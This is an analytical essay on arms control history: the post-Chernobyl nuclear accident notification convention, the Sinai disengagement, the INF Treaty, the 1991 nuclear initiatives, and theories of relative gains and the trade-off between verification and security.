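In November 2024 Russia used the channel shortly before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it was not required to give notice of launching a missile of that range. The warning probably reduced the chance that Washington would mistake the launch for a nuclear attack, but it did not stop the strike.

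The 1987 agreement, which has no end date, and the duty to announce launches both remained in force after New START expired in 2026. But the expiry removed the reason for almost all the bilateral messages that the American center counted under specific treaties in 2022. Of the others, 16 fell under the treaties on underground testing. The evidence of use stops in 2024, so it is uncertain whether operators in Washington and Moscow are still exchanging messages in late 2026.

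## 1986: The notification convention after Chernobyl

In 1986, while American and Soviet experts were still discussing the risk reduction centers, the reactor explosion at Chernobyl led a much larger group of countries to accept a duty to warn each other. Five months after the explosion, they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a second convention on emergency assistance. They negotiated both at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons.

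### From the explosion to the first statement

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, April 26. The next day, the authorities began evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat, where the plant's workers lived (BB.lv, *Chernobyl Disaster*, 2026), but they told the outside world nothing.

Foreign governments learned of the accident from their own instruments. On Monday morning a worker's clothes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometers away. *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986) reports that Forsmark sent 600 employees away before readings elsewhere in Sweden showed that the plant was not the source. Soviet officials denied responsibility until they heard that Sweden was preparing a report for the IAEA (The Citizen, 2018).

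That same day the Politburo, the Communist Party's top body, agreed to issue a statement. Its minutes, in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), show that Gorbachev and several colleagues wanted to move quickly. Dobrynin, who had just left the Washington embassy, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested giving special information to the "friends" who bought Soviet reactor equipment, and Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should come first. Nobody else brought up warning foreign governments.

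A television announcer read the statement at 9:02 p.m. on April 28, nearly 68 hours after the explosion. It said that an accident had damaged a reactor, that victims were receiving aid and that the government had set up a commission. It gave no time for the accident, no radiation readings and no forecast of where the cloud would go.

### The guidelines of 1984 and 1985

Australia proposed the two conventions in early May, and on May 21 the IAEA's board asked for drafts. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met from July 21 to August 15 and agreed on both texts. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted them on September 26. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect on October 27.

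The experts could work this fast partly because much of the content already existed. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) explains that governments then saw the benefits of a binding treaty but expected it to take a long time, so they decided to write advisory guidelines first, which negotiators might later turn into a treaty. The United States made a proposal in 1981, but its expert recalled in 1986 that other countries had not been ready for a convention.

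The IAEA published guidelines on emergency assistance in January 1984 (INFCIRC/310) and on notification in January 1985 (INFCIRC/321). American and Soviet experts helped write both. The table compares the 1985 set, *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*, with the notification convention.

| | Guidelines, January 1985 | Convention, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|
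| Legal force | Advice to neighboring countries that want to make their own arrangements | Binding on every party |
| Threshold | A possible or actual release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | An actual or likely release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
| Practical test | Give notice if the plant's emergency plan alerts outside authorities and its emergency zone extends over the border | None |
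| Timing | "Forthwith" | "Forthwith" |
| Contents | The facility, the time, nature and likely course of the accident, the release, weather and water conditions, monitoring results, protective measures | The same, plus the location, the cause and a forecast of how the release will behave |
| Confidentiality | Recipients keep the information confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender provides it in confidence |
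| Preparation | Contact points on duty at all hours, joint planning and exercises | Contact points on duty at all hours |

The convention made the duty to notify binding and extended it beyond neighbors, but it left out the practical test and joint planning in the 1985 guidelines. Argentina's expert complained that the text omitted some of the 1985 recommendations. Iran wanted the convention to mention advance emergency planning, but withdrew the idea when the United States objected. The guidelines were therefore more demanding on paper in some ways, but this is poor evidence that the crisis narrowed the agreement. Governments had been free to ignore the guidelines and had shown no sign of wanting to make them binding.

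The assistance convention also drew on earlier work, the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). Both put the country that asks for help in overall charge and let the helpers supervise their own team. Neither obliges anyone to send help. Luxembourg's expert doubted that Luxembourg would sign, partly because a state that had caused an accident could charge an affected country for helping it.

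### Who decides that an accident is reportable

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies the duty to notify to any reactor "wherever located," including those on warships and at military sites. It also covers fuel plants, waste sites, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and radioactive materials used in medicine, industry, research and spacecraft.

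Under the convention, the state responsible for a covered facility must report an accident there if a release of radioactive material has happened or is likely, the release has crossed or may cross a border, and it could matter for radiation safety in another country. The state must immediately tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where, then send further details as they become available.

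The convention sets no radiation level at which a country must notify others, so the country that had the accident makes the first judgment. The Dutch expert noted that this country decides both what counts as significant and how likely the release is to affect other countries. The American expert preferred to give that country the responsibility because it knows the most and because shared responsibility could cause confusion. These are good reasons to make it send the notice, but they don't explain why the threshold should be so vague.

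Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed a clearer test, under which a state would also have to report any accident that led it to take emergency measures for its own population. Some experts objected that this went beyond their mandate, and the proposal failed.

The Politburo's meeting on April 28 shows why the wording matters. Vladimir Dolgikh, briefing the others, said that the cloud had spread 60 kilometers. Chernobyl was several hundred kilometers from the nearest foreign country, so an official who knew only Dolgikh's figure could have argued that no notice was due yet. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, then said that the cloud had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before, which made it hard to deny that it might cross a border. Under the Austrian, Italian and Swiss proposal, the evacuation of Pripyat would have been enough to require notice, without a wind forecast.

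Other countries can detect a large radioactive release, which gives the convention one advantage over the 1971 duty to report false alarms. But they detect it when it reaches them, and a warning is most useful before then. If talks don't settle a dispute within a year, a party can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of this when it joins.

### Why weapons accidents were left to voluntary notice

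The hardest argument was over whether the convention should cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Seven countries, including France, India and Japan, wanted it to cover any nuclear accident that could affect another state. Australia's expert recalled that three of the five nuclear-weapon states had favored broad coverage from the start. The United States had not, and according to the IAEA minutes, its expert cited national security and argued that weapons accidents were not enough of a hazard to justify detailed rules. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report.

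One likely security concern was that a notice could reveal where nuclear weapons were. US policy was to neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried them, and a notice about a damaged warhead at sea would have confirmed that the ship did.

Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any coverage of weapons, even implicit coverage. The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the compulsory duty does not cover. Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States said they would do so voluntarily. France would have preferred a compulsory rule, but said states could still withhold information that might endanger their security. Spain had threatened to stay out of the convention, but accepted the compromise because of the nuclear powers' statements.

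About a week after the convention was adopted, Gorbachev sent Reagan a message about the damaged Soviet submarine off Bermuda, and this was consistent with the Soviet promise. The submarine carried reactors and nuclear missiles. Once in force, the convention would have required notice of a dangerous release from the reactors but not from the warheads.

### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan told the IAEA the same day that the plant was in trouble, but within days the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for better information. In April the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tons of slightly contaminated water into the Pacific, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japan could argue that the release was too weak to matter in another country.

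Fukushima is weak evidence of whether governments will report an accident they would rather hide, since television showed the explosions worldwide. It does show that a prompt first notice may contain little information, because a government can't pass on details that its own engineers don't have.

The ruthenium cloud of 2017 was a harder test of the convention. From late September, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal found in spent reactor fuel. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none reported an accident that could explain the cloud. France's radiation safety institute traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. In 2019 a large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson concluded that it had probably come from Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses spent fuel, but Russia denied this.

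If the cloud came from Mayak, it came from a facility that the convention clearly covers. But the levels that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, so Russia could have said the release was not significant for any other state. The French institute estimated that a similar release in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometers. If Russia had taken such measures, the test that Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted in 1986 would have required it to notify other states.

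### Reactor safety took eight years

The notification convention does nothing to make a reactor safer. After Chernobyl, countries asked the IAEA for more safety reviews, and the number of missions to check how plants were run rose from 6 in 1986 to 11 in 1989. But Fischer stresses in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that these missions could only make recommendations.

Binding rules came with the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. Its drafting also started from existing work, the safety principles that an IAEA advisory group had completed in 1988. It covers only civilian power plants on land, and it requires each government to have a regulator, assess its plants and prepare for emergencies. The parties report on their own performance and review one another's reports, normally every three years. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. A government that cannot upgrade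 an unsafe plant must close it as soon as practically possible, but it can consider its energy needs and the economic effects when choosing the date.

Reporting an accident causes a government some embarrassment, while rebuilding or closing a reactor can cost billions of dollars and leave a region short of electricity. Fischer reports that by the autumn of 1996 experts had identified the main improvements that Chernobyl-type reactors needed, but that progress varied considerably between plants and much of the funding was lacking. The last reactor at Chernobyl itself ran until December 2000.

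In response to the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the 1994 convention in 2013 that set stricter requirements for preventing large radioactive releases, including from existing plants. In 2015 the parties declined to adopt it and issued a nonbinding declaration instead.

### A convention among many states as evidence

Chernobyl is fairly good evidence that a crisis can deepen an agreement. Between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, governments accepted only advice on notification. Five months after Chernobyl, they accepted much of the same content as legally binding, although it is harder to say how much this depended on already having a text. Fischer sees a broader pattern in which countries with advanced nuclear industries limited the IAEA's role when nuclear power was going well and expanded it when things went badly.

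The convention is weaker evidence about deals between two rivals. Many of the governments in Vienna had no nuclear weapons, and some, like Luxembourg, had no reactors. Those without reactors wanted warnings and would rarely have to give any. A warning about a civilian reactor also gives a rival almost no military advantage. Governments with reactors had another reason to agree: they needed to win back the public. Italy's expert said it would be difficult to keep developing nuclear power without public support.

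Consensus also allowed a few reluctant governments to narrow the text for everyone. Iran's expert blamed two countries for blocking full coverage and had threatened to block the agreement in return. When only two rivals negotiate, each can refuse a clause, but neither faces pressure from dozens of other governments to accept it.

The clause on weapons comes closest in the convention to a bargain over a core advantage. The worst reactor accident in history and four weeks of pressure from other governments led the United States to accept only a clause saying that states "may" give notice.

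## 1973–1991: Crises that led to deeper agreements, and crises that led to none

After Chernobyl, governments accepted a binding duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents but no limits on their weapons. Egypt and Israel accepted much more after the October 1973 war, as did the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987 and 1991. The Egyptian-Israeli and US-Soviet agreements count against the pattern of narrow, low-cost agreements, although it is debatable how much each owed to the crisis before it.

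### Sinai after the October 1973 war

Egypt opened the war on October 6 by sending troops across the Suez Canal into the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967. Israeli forces later crossed to the west side of the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army, so when the fighting stopped in late October, each side had troops behind the other's lines. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni 1998) shows how much this strained both sides. Egypt could supply its trapped army only under UN supervision. Israel needed about 100,000 troops to hold its ground west of the canal, and with so many reservists in uniform, its economy fell to 70 percent of capacity.

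In January 1974 Egypt and Israel agreed to separate their armies. Israel withdrew to about 20 kilometers east of the Suez Canal, UN troops patrolled a buffer zone, and each side could keep only 7,000 troops and 30 tanks in the strip on its side of the zone. In a second agreement, signed in September 1975 and known as Sinai II, Israel gave up the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for large armored forces across the peninsula. It also gave up oil fields that supplied about half its oil.

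The two sides had started far apart on the new troop limits. The table compares their positions, as given in a 1975 American memo in the Ford Library, with the text they signed.

| Limit for each side's zone | Israel's position | Egypt's position | Sinai II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 7,000 | 21,000 | 8,000 |
| Tanks | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| Artillery pieces | 36 | 120 | 72 |
| Antiaircraft missiles | None | 15 battalions | None within 10 kilometers behind the zone |

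Egypt accepted limits close to Israel's figures and got land and oil in return.

Israel had wanted to keep its listening post near the passes to warn of an attack. The text in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1975) allowed each country one surveillance station in the buffer zone, with up to 250 staff. Up to 200 American civilians checked what went in and out of both stations and watched the passes from three posts of their own. Sensors in the ground picked up vibration, sound and metal. When one went off, an operator looked for the cause and reported any military movement to both sides. American planes surveyed the area every 7 to 10 days, and UN troops inspected the forces in the limited-force zones.

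The sensors went off about 200 times a day, mostly because of permitted traffic or natural disturbances. From February 1976 to January 1980 the Americans reported 90 violations, 67 by Israel, 2 by Egypt, and the rest by unidentified aircraft or people. All were minor, and a joint commission settled them. The American ground monitoring cost $92.7 million. Vannoni considers it a major contributor to the 1979 peace treaty, but he worked at a center that promotes this kind of monitoring. President Sadat's decision to visit Jerusalem in 1977 probably mattered more.

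The agreement was deep because the passes were a core advantage for Israel, even though both countries could keep as many tanks as they liked elsewhere. There is also good evidence that the war made the agreement possible. In 1970, and again about six months before the war, Israel's defense minister, Moshe Dayan, had proposed withdrawing to a line in front of the passes, but hardly anyone took the idea seriously.

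The 1973 war left both armies in positions they could not sustain, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev could carry on as before after the near-disaster of the Cuban missile crisis. Kissinger, who negotiated both Sinai agreements, could also call on the president to pressure Israel or promise it aid. Even so, the Israeli parliament approved Sinai II by only 70 to 43, with 7 abstentions, according to ECF's *Israeli-Egyptian Interim Agreement (Sinai II, 1975)*.

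### The INF Treaty: the fears of 1983 or Gorbachev?

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes that the superpowers had never before agreed to eliminate a whole category of nuclear weapons. According to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out one large gap in the treaty, which let both sides reuse the warheads on other weapons.

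The inspections went far beyond anything the two countries had accepted before. In the first three years, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, 129 American teams went to watch the Soviets destroy missiles, and 64 more escorted Soviet inspectors who were watching missiles being destroyed in the United States. Each country also stationed up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains why the Americans chose Votkinsk, in the Urals. The plant had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was now making the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked very similar from the outside. The Americans could not reliably tell the two apart by satellite, but inspectors at the gate could check what left the plant.

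The proposal to eliminate these missiles predated the crises of 1983. Reagan had offered in November 1981 not to deploy new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, and Moscow refused. The crisis in relations at first stopped the negotiations. In November 1983, the month of Able Archer, the Soviet delegation walked out because the American missiles had started to arrive.

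The best case that the 1983 war scare had an influence concerns Reagan, who wrote in a memoir that he had discovered many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. He gave a conciliatory speech in January 1984, and a year later the two governments agreed to resume talks, two months before Gorbachev took power. But no treaty was in sight until Gorbachev made a series of concessions. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that the United States first accept limits on missile defense, and that July he agreed to scrap the Soviet missiles in Asia as well. If fear had been enough, the Soviet leaders of 1984 should have made concessions first, since the danger was most recent then.

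*Enemies in Agreement* gives another reason to credit the change of Soviet leader. On September 10, 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks this doubt helped, because no treaty had seemed worth signing while American officials were sure the Soviet Union would cheat, but a treaty with strict inspections became worth the risk once they were unsure. The fears of 1983 may have made Reagan more willing to talk, but they do not explain the treaty's terms.

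### Parallel cuts after the coup of August 1991

On August 19, 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup collapsed in two days, but in Washington it raised the question of who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. On September 27 President Bush announced large cuts in American nuclear forces and challenged Gorbachev to match them. Gorbachev replied eight days later with cuts of his own, and Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced more in January 1992. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, gives the main numbers:

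- The United States brought home about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 short-range missile warheads from Europe and destroyed them, along with 400 more that it kept at home.
- It removed all tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, and destroyed about half of them.
- Gorbachev promised to eliminate all nuclear artillery, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to take 503 long-range missiles off alert.
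- The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later.

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, estimates that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service.

Both governments could move quickly because they didn't have to negotiate. Bush told allies and Gorbachev only hours before the announcement, and Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, describe a small Soviet team preparing the reply. But without a negotiated agreement, neither side could check the other's cuts. The two governments exchanged progress reports at first, but the Russian ones became less and less informative and then stopped. Russian officials have since denied that the pledges still bind them.

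Much of what the two presidents gave up had already lost its value. American officers thought that advanced conventional weapons could do many of the same jobs, and European allies were resisting new ground-launched nuclear weapons. Bush canceled three missile programs that the Senate had voted not to fund earlier that September. The bombers that Gorbachev took off alert were not normally on alert. The coup still mattered, because small, scattered warheads are the easiest to steal and several Soviet republics that held them were about to become independent.

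In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early argue that these conditions alone do not explain the American cuts, and that Bush himself is a necessary part of the explanation. They find that prospect theory best explains his decision. The theory holds that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

The depth of the initiatives is hard to judge. Koch reports that Washington was ready to carry out most of its cuts alone, so the American cuts, though enormous, had little depth when measured against what the United States would have done anyway. The Soviet cuts probably had more, because Gorbachev would have found it harder to retire so many weapons without American cuts to point to.

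In November 1991 Congress dropped a proposal to spend $1 billion on aid to the Soviet Union. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar then won support for a smaller program to help transport, store and destroy Soviet weapons. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8, and in December Bush signed the law, which provided up to $400 million from the defense budget. A few years earlier, neither government would have accepted the United States paying for its rival's disarmament. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia, and over two decades the program helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads.

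### SALT I and the ABM Treaty: core forces without a crisis

In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the interim agreement on offensive missiles, the two main results of SALT I. No near-disaster had prompted these agreements, and if anything, a crisis delayed them. The White House had planned to announce the talks on August 21, 1968, but Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia the night before, and the talks did not start until November 1969.

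The ABM Treaty limited each side to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Both governments agreed not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance, so neither had to admit inspectors. The interim agreement was weaker. It allowed 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet land-based launchers but did not limit warheads, so each side could put several on one missile.

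The ABM Treaty was a deep agreement. In 1969 Nixon had announced a plan for up to twelve sites, and the United States built only one, which it closed in 1976. But the program already had political and technical problems. It had survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie, and an attacker could overwhelm the interceptors by adding warheads. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because it served disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. People who wanted fewer weapons and people who wanted to compete in other areas could both vote for it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

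### Crises that led to no agreement

Other crises of the Cold War were followed by little or nothing on paper.

- In October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin. The four powers responsible for the city did not sign an agreement on access to it until September 1971.
- In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and Moscow hinted at a nuclear strike. Kosygin tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator refused to connect him. The two countries signed a treaty on the eastern border in May 1991.
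- In October 1973 the United States raised its nuclear alert. Vannoni notes that some historians consider this the most dangerous moment since the Cuban missile crisis. The superpowers limited the size of underground tests the following July, but they added no rules about alerts or sending troops to other countries' wars.

The 1973 war led to deep agreements between Egypt and Israel but not between their patrons. Washington and Moscow could end their alert and leave, while the Egyptian and Israeli armies were still facing each other.

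Crises that led to no agreement are much more common than this short list suggests. Political scientists have cataloged more than 470 international crises since 1918, while *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. Even if each agreement had followed a different crisis after 1918, more than half of the crises would have led to none.

We can't tell a cause from a coincidence if we study only the crises that led to deep agreements. Suppose outsiders offered to monitor a deal in three of the four such crises, and in 30 of the 40 crises that led to none. The rate is 75 percent in both groups, so the offers alone can't explain why the outcomes differed.

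Both lists also have gaps. Moscow hid its false alarm of September 1983, and nobody knows how many similar events are still secret. Vaynman's count includes only written agreements, so it would probably leave out the parallel cuts of 1991 and cannot include steps that a government takes alone.

### Statistical work on shocks and arms control

The best-known statistical study of shocks is Goertz and Diehl's *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries* (1995). They compared the dates of long-running rivalries with the dates of large political shocks: world wars, civil wars, territorial changes, shifts in the balance of power and the independence of new states. They also used event history analysis, which estimates how conditions change the chance of an event in a given year. They concluded that a shock was a "modest necessary condition" for a rivalry to start or end. World wars, civil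 wars and independence had the strongest effects.

This means that rivalries seldom ended without a shock, but not that shocks usually ended them. The shocks were also much bigger than a false alarm or a collision at sea. The Cuban missile crisis would not count as one, while the breakup of the Soviet Union would count as several. The study therefore fits the cuts of 1991 but provides little evidence about hotlines.

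Later work gives domestic politics a larger role. *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* tested shocks, security concerns and domestic politics together on 63 rivalries, and emphasized domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue. In the 2014 dissertation behind *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman tested the argument about leadership changes and unrest on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. The argument held up after controlling for other influences.

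Neither study isolates the effect of a near-disaster on arms control. Bidgood (2024) examined that effect in *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control* and credited leaders' earlier beliefs more than the crises themselves. In the later *Why Leaders Pursue Arms Control*, Bidgood examines how crises and existing beliefs combine to lead leaders to negotiate. Nuclear crises have been rare, so statistics may never settle the matter, and nobody seems to have tested whether crises make agreements deeper or shallower.

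### What the deep cases had in common

No single condition was clearly present in all four cases.

| Case | Outside monitor | Change of leader | Rival in collapse | Weapon that had lost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai, 1974–75 | Yes, the UN and the United States | In part: Yitzhak Rabin replaced Golda Meir in Israel between the two agreements | No | No |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | No | Nixon took office in 1969 | No | Yes |
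| INF Treaty, 1987 | No | Yes, Gorbachev | Not yet | In part: other Soviet missiles could hit the same targets |
| Cuts of 1991–92 | No | Yes, Yeltsin in the second round | Yes | Yes |

Each condition also has counterexamples. A UN force stood between Egypt and Israel from 1956 until May 1967, when Egypt told it to leave, and war broke out less than three weeks later. The American monitors of 1975 were harder to remove because Egypt and Israel could end their role only by asking together, although the United States could withdraw them if they were in danger or no longer needed. An outside monitor is therefore more useful if neither side can remove it alone.

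A new leader may want the same things as the old one. Yuri Andropov replaced Brezhnev in November 1982, and a year later the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks. This supports Bidgood's emphasis on what leaders believe more than on whether they are new.

CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* argues that the Soviet collapse made arms cuts much easier because it removed the ideological conflict that had made each side suspect the other's every move. But a deal made while one side is weak may not last once that side recovers. Koch writes that many Russian officials reportedly see the 1991 initiatives as an unpleasant reminder of their country's weakness at the time.

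Governments can also give up an outdated weapon without an agreement, as the United States did with its airborne bombers in 1968. Almost any weapon looks dispensable after a government has scrapped it, so evidence of its declining value needs to come from before the deal. The Senate's votes provide that evidence for the ABM Treaty and the cuts of 1991. The evidence is much weaker for the INF Treaty, since the Soviet Union had spent a decade deploying the SS-20 and NATO had risked huge protests to respond.

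## Why rivals avoid deeper deals: relative gains, verification and distrust

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, roughly 2.2 percent of what the world produced. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find it puzzling that rivals seldom agree to limit arms, since two rivals that each bought half as many missiles might be just as safe and have money left over. Political scientists have proposed several explanations since the 1980s, each based on a different obstacle. How much a crisis should help rivals reach a deal therefore depends on the explanation.

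### Relative gains

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco criticized colleagues who expected states to cooperate whenever both would gain. Grieco argued that a state may turn down a profitable deal because its partner would profit more and could later use the difference against it. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes, gives Grieco's formula:

U = V − K(W − V)

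Here U is how much a state values the deal, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and K is how much it minds falling behind. Dividing U by 1 + K simplifies the formula to V − kW, where k = K/(1 + K), without changing which deals the state accepts. If K is 4, k is 0.8.

Suppose a deal gives one rival a gain of a and the other a gain of b, and both weight the other's gain by the same k. The first accepts if a − kb is at least zero, and the second accepts if b − ka is at least zero. Both accept only when a/b is between k and 1/k, or between 0.8 and 1.25 if k = 0.8. They would accept a deal with gains of 10 and 9, but not one with gains of 10 and 7. The state that would gain 7 values that deal at 7 − (0.8 × 10) = −1, so it rejects the deal even though it would be better off with it.

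Under this formula, rivals can still reach a deal if k is below 1 and the bigger winner can compensate the other side. The deal's combined value to the two sides is (1 − k)(a + b), which is positive when k is below 1, so some division of the gains will satisfy both. If the bigger winner gives up one unit to the other side, gains of 10 and 7 become 9 and 8, which both rivals accept. Egypt and Israel did something similar in Sinai II, which traded troop limits for land and oil.

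Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, makes this objection more generally, arguing that relative gains can block a deal only if the states cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves their current bargaining power, and that supporters of the theory have not explained when this happens. It may happen with military advantages, which are harder to divide than money. The Soviet idea of limiting submarine patrols would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union, and it is hard to think of a payment that would have made up for the difference.

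Two other replies concern when the worry should be weak. Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that this worry impedes cooperation between two rivals but matters much less with more than two. Suppose five states compete and each compares its own gain with the average gain of the other four. If two of them make a deal and the rest gain nothing, a partner's gain of b raises that average by only b/4. With k still at 0.8, the range of acceptable ratios widens to between 0.2 and 5. This may partly explain why dozens of governments could agree on nuclear accident warnings in five months.

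Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* attributes states' concern with relative gains to their circumstances rather than to a fixed desire to be ahead. In Powell's model, a rival's extra gain is dangerous only if the rival could use it in a war worth fighting. If the losses from war would exceed anything a state could win, states can ignore who gains more. By this logic, two countries with secure nuclear forces should care little about who gains more from a safety measure, but a lot about anything that might let one destroy the other's missiles first.

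The evidence for the relative-gains theory is weaker than its reputation suggests. Grieco's best-known case is trade negotiations between the United States and the European Community, which were allies. Fearon finds little sign that either feared the other would turn its gains into military threats or extortion. They bargained hard for a larger share, but buyers and sellers do that too. The theory should work best for military rivals, and it helps explain why they easily agree on hotlines, since both sides gain about equally from a working line. Snidal also finds that relative gains matter less when neither side is tempted to cheat in the first place, which is true of a hotline.

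### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman think the most familiar explanation for the lack of arms control, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can open its bases and factories to inspectors. But inspectors see other things too. Fearon quotes Khrushchev comparing inspectors to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese, after the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that they would spy.

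In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and the other tries to catch it. Let S be the value to the first state of staying in the deal, and G what it would gain from having the new weapon. A secret program costs i and succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability d. Success also reveals the program, so the cheater loses S either way unless the program fails and stays hidden. Leaving out the discount for later periods, cheating does not pay as long as

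(q + d(1 − q))S ≥ qG − i.

Suppose S is 10, q is 0.2, G is 35 and i is 1. The right side is then 6 and the left side is 2 + 8d, so the transparency requirement, the minimum chance of detection d, is 0.5. For a weapon worth 45 instead of 35, it rises to 0.75.

The security requirement sets an upper limit on monitoring. More intrusive monitoring shows a state's rival where its bases are and how well it defends them. At some point the rival would rather use that knowledge to attack or outbuild the state than keep the deal. If that point is at 0.6, monitoring between 0.5 and 0.6 can support a ban on the weapon worth 35. No level of monitoring can support a ban on the weapon worth 45, so the two states will sign nothing.

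There are two ways around the problem. If satellites and spies already provide a detection rate of 0.5, the ban on the weapon worth 35 needs no inspectors. If inspections reveal nothing of military value, the upper limit disappears and some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

#### Iraq, the naval treaties and the INF inspections

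By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect his own life. The Special Security Office, which was in charge of hiding the weapons programs, also guarded Saddam. Inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived because they were big enough to hide weapons work. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. On captured tapes, his senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most officials in Washington took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide.

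The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain refused to admit them because its military stocks were dangerously low. The head of the Admiralty did not want to expose the "bareness of the cupboard," since France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

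The trade-off eased during the negotiations on the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed intrusive inspections at only one production plant, where a sensor would identify banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, whose exposure would be embarrassing but not dangerous.

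#### How much the trade-off explains

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They also rely heavily on officials' statements about inspections, and those officials may have had other motives. Fearon notes that American officers often raised monitoring problems as a respectable way to oppose terms they disliked. Matthew Evangelista's research on the 1950s found that most American officials doubted a disarmament deal could be verified but preferred an arms buildup anyway.

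The Iraqi case is more convincing because Iraq suffered so much for refusing to open up. The theory is also right about which weapons rivals limited. The negotiators of the partial test ban and SALT I chose limits that each side could check from outside, and the dispute over underground test inspections also fits the theory.

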